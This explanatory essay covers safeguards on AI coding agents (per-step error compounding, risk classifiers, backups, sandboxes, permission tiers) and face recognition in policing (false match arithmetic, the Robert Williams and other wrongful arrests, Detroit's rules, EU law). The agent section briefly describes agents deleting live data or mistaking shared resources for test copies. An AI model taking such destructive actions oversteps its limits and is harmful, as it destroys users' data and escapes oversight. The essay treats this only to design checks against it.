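Unlike benefit claims, which an office can usually decide separately, an agent's actions depend on one another, so small error rates add up. Li and colleagues give a formula for how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that n steps are all correct is at least pⁿ. This lower bound falls to about one half after 13 steps at 95% per step, and after 68 steps at 99%. Agents can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so the formula understates the chance that the final result is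 correct. But an agent can't repair a deletion that has no backup, so Li and colleagues would also place a check before every irreversible action.

A harmless step can also make a later one harmful. An agent might write a clean-up script, which changes nothing in the database, and then run it, which looks routine but may delete the orders. A user who sees only the second prompt is unlikely to notice. Claude Code's classifier therefore has instructions to judge what a script will do when it runs, and to treat a chain of commands as one action.

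Approving a plan is another way to consider the steps together. The shop's programmer could see "remove the old database" in a list of six steps and ask which database the agent means. But the approval covers only the steps in the plan, and an agent often discovers halfway through that it needs to do something else.

### Making mistakes reversible

Programmers can often arrange in advance to undo a mistake in software, for example by saving a copy to restore, which isn't possible for the harm an eviction does to a tenant's life.

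The simplest way to undo an agent's edits is version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control. If so, it recommends letting the agent edit files, and if not, it recommends read-only access. The same edit can therefore be in a different tier depending on whether someone can undo it. OpenAI also advises users to save versions often so they can go back in small steps.

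*Parallax* (2026) proposes that before any destructive action, the system should save enough to restore what was there. Suppose, for example, that one in 100 deletions is a mistake and that losing the shop's orders would cost £5,000. Each deletion then has an expected cost of £50. Asking a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes lowers that to about £43. A backup that takes £20 of work to restore lowers the expected cost to 20p, plus the price of keeping the backup, without asking anyone. The shop would still lose any orders that arrived after the last backup, and someone has to test that the backup can be restored.

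A test environment goes further by keeping the agent away from the live system. The agent works on a copy of the database, and a person or a separate program applies the finished change. If the agent deletes the copy, the shop loses a few minutes.

These methods stop working once an action reaches the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own record of its work, which a system can always wind back, from the changes the agent has made elsewhere. For example, a sent email cannot be unsent. Some outside actions can be partly reversed, such as by refunding a payment or cancelling an order, so *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo an outside effect such as a payment.

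### Sorting by type or by consequence

The simplest permission systems sort actions by type. In the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, reading files needed no approval, while editing them and running commands did. Rules like these are fast and predictable, and a company can check them before anything runs. But the same delete command can remove a scratch file or a year of orders, and reading a file can expose customers' addresses. Rules that look for particular words in a command can also fail, because there is usually more than one way to write the command.

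Sorting actions by consequence depends on the circumstances. Anthropic graded past sessions on a scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the project scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Auto mode checks similar facts before an action runs, such as whether code is being uploaded to a private or a public store, and whether a command that discards work would delete anything unsaved.

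This approach could greatly reduce the number of prompts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so asking about those alone would mean one prompt per 125 actions. Each prompt could also be more useful if it showed whether the user could undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests categories such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things, which should make sense to people who don't program.

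But somebody has to judge the consequence correctly, and misjudging it is a common mistake for agents. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, much as the shop's agent mistook live orders for old data. Claude itself made the 0.8% estimate, and it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

Both products therefore use fixed rules for clear cases and a judgement of risk for the rest. The shop can do the same. It can label the live database in advance, forbid the agent to delete it, and give the agent a password that works only on the test copy. These limits protect the live database even if the agent, the classifier and a tired programmer all misidentify it as old.

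## Face recognition in policing: a match that may not justify an arrest

Face recognition programs help police identify people in images, such as stills from a shop's security camera. Many American police departments let detectives weigh the result when choosing whom to investigate but forbid an arrest based on it alone. This limit is hard to keep because the same detective often makes both decisions.

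### How an accurate program names the wrong person

The program converts the face in the police's picture, called the probe image, into a list of numbers. It compares these with the numbers for every photo in a database, such as one of past mugshots, and gives each photo a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring people as a ranked list, and an examiner or detective picks one of them or none.

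Suppose the database holds one million faces and the program wrongly matches photos of two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons (its false match rate). Each search makes a million comparisons, so on average it returns photos of ten innocent people.

A face recognition program will usually rank a robber first if his photo is in the database. If it isn't, the top candidate is the innocent person who looks most like him. Suppose the police run 100 searches, the robber is in the database in 40 of them, and the program ranks him first in 95% of those 40. The top candidate is then right in 38 searches and wrong in 62, even though the program rarely misses a robber whose photo is in the database.

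A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong leads. Suppose it lowers the false match rate to 1 in 10 million, but the program then finds only 80% of the robbers in the database. The 100 searches produce 32 correct leads and six or seven wrong ones, and most of the others return nobody. The police miss six robbers they would have found with the looser threshold. They would probably miss many more if the images were blurry, because blur lowers the score of a true match.

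Nobody knows how closely real searches resemble this example. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the programs are nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but that nobody has independently tested them as police typically use them. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they did white men. The best programs now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, but most still misidentify people with darker skin more often.

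### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose program returned hundreds of possible matches. An examiner picked Robert Williams from his expired driving licence photo. She later explained under oath that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips.

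Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary from the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, explains that police showed the line-up to a security contractor who had not been in the store. The contractor had seen only the poor footage the program had used, but picked Williams. A detective used this identification to get an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how weak the evidence was.

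In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a false face match. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and the detective could have learned this by asking where he had been. Detroit's police chief at the time called the investigation "sloppy".

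### Why a witness's choice may add almost nothing

The police's two pieces of evidence against Williams, the match and the contractor's choice, came from the same images. The contractor could say only that Williams looked like the man in the video, which was why the program had already selected him.

A witness who was at the scene knows more than the contractor did, but the program can still make the line-up unreliable. It searches a huge number of faces for the one most like the culprit's, and police then ask the witness whether that person looks familiar. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told The Washington Post that "of course they're going to pick him," because the resemblance may be too close for many people to tell the difference.

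The 100 searches above can show how much weaker a line-up is as evidence when the innocent suspects are look-alikes. Suppose police put each top candidate in a line-up, and the witness picks the robber 70% of the time when he is in it. If the 62 innocent suspects looked no more like the robber than the other people in the line-up, the witness might pick 10% of them. That would make about 27 correct choices and six wrong ones, so a choice would be right 81% of the time. If the witness instead picks 60% of them because they are look-alikes, there are 37 wrong choices, and a choice is right only 42% of the time, barely better than the 38% that the police started with.

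A detective who treats the match and the choice as separate evidence is therefore counting the resemblance twice, as some radiologists in the earlier section did with a program's predictions. Phone records and receipts are better evidence because they can show where the suspect was without relying on his face.

### Detroit's rules

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled without admitting liability. It paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) reproduces in full. The court can enforce them for four years.

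Detroit police may run a face recognition search only when investigating certain violent crimes or a serious home invasion, so they could no longer run one over stolen watches. A match does not give them probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest, even when combined with a line-up, so they must establish it by other methods. Two commanding officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows a match.

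The rules also limit the line-up. A supervisor must first confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have ruled out the Shinola contractor. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photos one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the match.

Police may not include the photo that the program found in the line-up. An earlier police chief compared using that photo to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup", according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Using a different photo of the suspect helps only a little, because he still looks like the culprit. The requirement for other evidence helps much more, because the police must find a reason to suspect him that does not depend on his appearance.

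Any warrant request must include a report on the search. The report describes the quality of the probe image and warns that any match is false if the culprit is not in the database. It also states how many other photos of the suspect were in the database. If the program matched one of a man's photos but not four others, the magistrate has a reason to doubt the match.

Other places have looser rules. Maryland's law forbids using a match as the "sole basis" for probable cause and requires "additional, independently obtained evidence". The ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to specify that a line-up held after a face recognition search does not count as independent evidence. Without that clarification, a Maryland detective could argue that a case like the one against Williams satisfied the law.

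A department's rules can also require more than the courts do. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face recognition program had matched her to petrol station video, and the victim picked her from a line-up that included the matched photo. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a federal judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal.

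### How far police follow such rules

The Washington Post examined how often police look for other evidence after a match. It identified 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those had records detailed enough to judge. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

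This count shows that written rules often fail. But it covers departments rather than arrests, so it can't be used to tell whether a typical department broke its rules once or routinely. The 23 departments were also not a random sample, and departments that keep good records may be more careful than most.

Florence, Kentucky, was one of the 15, with four such arrests. In a later case involving its police, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank there in August 2024, and a program linked his face to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine report on the case, describes the two men as sharing little more than being Black and having facial hair. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

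In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The department's policy already treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what happened.

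The rules are hard to enforce partly because magistrates often don't know that a program was involved. The detective in Osorio's case wrote that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools". According to the AI Incident Database, Miami police ran 2,500 face recognition searches between 2020 and 2024 and made at least 186 arrests, but fewer than 7% of defendants were told about the technology. A magistrate who reads only that a witness identified the suspect cannot know that the program chose a look-alike for the line-up.

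Two neighbouring police departments in North Dakota treated the same match differently. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after Fargo police matched her to a photo on a false identity card used in bank thefts. Fargo has acknowledged errors in the investigation. Her lawsuit alleges that West Fargo police had reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds that West Fargo's policy forbids relying on a match alone. If her account is right, such a rule can work when officers take it seriously.

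By September 2026 researchers knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face recognition match. That is few compared with the number of searches, but most departments do not have to report using the technology, so the true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher.

### What changed in Detroit

Detroit publishes unusually good figures on its face recognition searches. The figures in the table come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) and the local news site BridgeDetroit, which reports a 2024 total of 28 rather than 27.

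| Year | Searches | Searches that produced a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

The police attribute the fall in searches to the new rules, and they are probably right about much of it. However, searches had already dropped from 136 in 2021, and the department announced tighter rules in August 2023, after publicity about Woodruff's arrest, so the settlement can't explain the whole decline.

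The figures also do not show whether the remaining searches are handled better. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that broke the policy in 2025 up to mid-September, but this is the police's own count, and it covers searches rather than arrests. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many arrests or convictions followed a match. It has completed the audit of past cases that the settlement required but did not immediately provide the findings. Detroit's three known wrongful arrests came from several hundred searches, so nine searches would probably have led to no wrongful arrests even under the old rules.

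The city may have prevented wrongful arrests mainly by searching less. Officers who have to find other evidence anyway have less reason to run a search. Fewer searches benefit people like Williams, but the figures do not show how many violent crimes went unsolved as a result.

### Legal bars in France and the European Union

Some laws exclude a program's output even if other evidence supports it. Under France's 1978 data protection law, no court decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could be based on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The current law keeps the ban for courts.

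The French rule would probably have barred the judge from using COMPAS scores at all when sentencing Eric Loomis, whereas Wisconsin's court let judges consider them. The rule would not have helped Robert Williams, because a face match identifies a person rather than assessing their character.

France's milder rule influenced European data protection law, including what is now Article 22 of the GDPR. While drafting an earlier version in 1992, the European Commission warned that a computer's result can look so objective that the person deciding gives it too much weight and abandons their own responsibility. This concern about automation bias applies most strongly to courts, where a mistake can send someone to prison for years.

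Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI predictions of whether a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble gives nationality, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. It cites the presumption of innocence and says people should be judged on what they have done. That objection would hold even if the predictions were accurate, whereas Detroit's rules would be less necessary if matches were almost never wrong.

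The ban does not cover programs that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. Police could use a program to analyse the phone records of a suspect whom a witness saw leaving the scene, but not to list the residents of a district who seem likely to become burglars because of their age, debts and address. The word "solely" makes it debatable whether the ban covers tools that add a few facts about past conduct. The Act generally treats those as high-risk systems, which are legal but must meet extra requirements.

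The Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Searching recorded footage, as Detroit did, is legal, but the Act classifies it as high-risk.

| Rule | What it excludes | What it still allows |
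|---|---|---|
| Detroit's police rules | Counting a match towards the grounds for an arrest | Using a match to choose whom to investigate |
| Maryland's law | A match as the sole basis for probable cause | A match supported by independent evidence |
| France's rule for courts | Basing a judgment of behaviour on an automated personality profile | Automated information of other kinds |
| EU ban on crime prediction | Predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for an assessment already based on facts about a crime |
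| EU rule on searches of recorded footage | Harmful legal decisions by police based solely on a match | A match as one part of the evidence |

### Two people to confirm a match

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

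The Act goes further for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover checks of whether someone is who they claim to be, such as those at passport gates.

The two-person check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can make someone lose their freedom, so the exception may remove the check where it is most needed. Even when the exception applies, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match from recorded footage.

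These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The bans on crime prediction and live face recognition remain in force.

A second check is useful if the two people make different mistakes. In the first version of the example, the program produced 62 wrong leads. If each checker would accept 30% of them, and their mistakes were unrelated, about six would get past both. If the second checker always agreed with the first, about 19 would. The word "separately" in the Act is therefore important, and a police force should hide the first checker's answer from the second.

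Two careful people can both accept a look-alike as a match because they are comparing the same two faces. Since 2019, Detroit has required analysts to verify matches and a supervisor to approve them, but this did not prevent Woodruff's arrest in 2023. A second person would help much more by checking where the suspect was that day than by studying the face again.

### Whether police should see a match at all

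The main argument for exclusion is that people can't easily discount what they have seen. The Washington Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly match a print that a computer had placed at the top of its list, because the ranking affected how they saw the prints.

Detectives can also let a match shape the rest of an investigation. In St. Louis, police ran a blurry picture of an attacker in a hood and a surgical mask through face recognition software and picked Christopher Gatlin from the results. The victim had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. In the line-up, he first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer prompted him to think again. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he removed his ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the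 charges.

Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that Gatlin's lawsuit now names Amazon's cloud business as the supplier of the program. Amazon replies that its terms forbid police from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it does not know how the St. Louis police used it. If the allegation is correct, the police relied on the program for a use its supplier had prohibited.

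Evidence against a match may not change an officer's mind. A casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger carried a driving licence with his photo and a different name from the banned man's. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a police officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the licensing department and arrested him. The officer later testified that the arrest had needed corroboration and had none.

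A correct face recognition match can still lead to a wrongful arrest. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent cheque for $36,000 after a program identified him in a bank's video. The match was correct, but Vernau had been cashing his own cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Checking the time of the transaction would have prevented his arrest, but better face recognition would not have.

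But excluding matches altogether would deprive police of valuable leads. In the example, a search narrows a million people down to one who has a 38% chance of being the robber. That match is far too weak to justify an arrest, but it is very useful to a detective with no other lead. Police used face recognition to help identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, and investigators then gathered phone location data and social media posts to support their cases.

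Milwaukee's police banned all use of face recognition in February 2026. FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned* reports that the department still thought the technology useful for finding violent criminals but valued public trust more. The police union objected that the city should have adopted safeguards instead. Police in Austin and San Francisco got round local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*.

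Detroit's compromise loses fewer cases, because a detective with a correct lead can often find other evidence, such as phone records, stolen goods or a witness who knows the suspect. The police lose only the cases in which they find no evidence besides the match. Some of those suspects are guilty, but an innocent person in that position would also have the most trouble showing that the match was wrong.

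Departments can also use a match as a lead while keeping it from some people, much as Canada hides its program's analysis from visa officers. The witness and the officer who runs the line-up do not need to know about the match. A second detective could review the alibi and physical evidence before learning whom the program picked. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks after a match even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. A detective who saw that evidence first might well have looked for the other man.

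A magistrate needs to know about a face recognition match to judge whether the rest of the evidence is independent of it. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon of Florida, alleges that an officer left two things out of the warrant application: the poor quality of the probe image, and licence-plate records suggesting that Dillon's cars were elsewhere. A magistrate who had seen both might have refused the warrant.

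Concealing the use of face recognition can also put a sound prosecution at risk. In Cleveland, police searched Qeyeon Tolbert's home after a match and found evidence that led to a murder charge, but they had not told the judge who approved the search that they had used the program. The trial judge excluded the evidence, which was central to the case. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.
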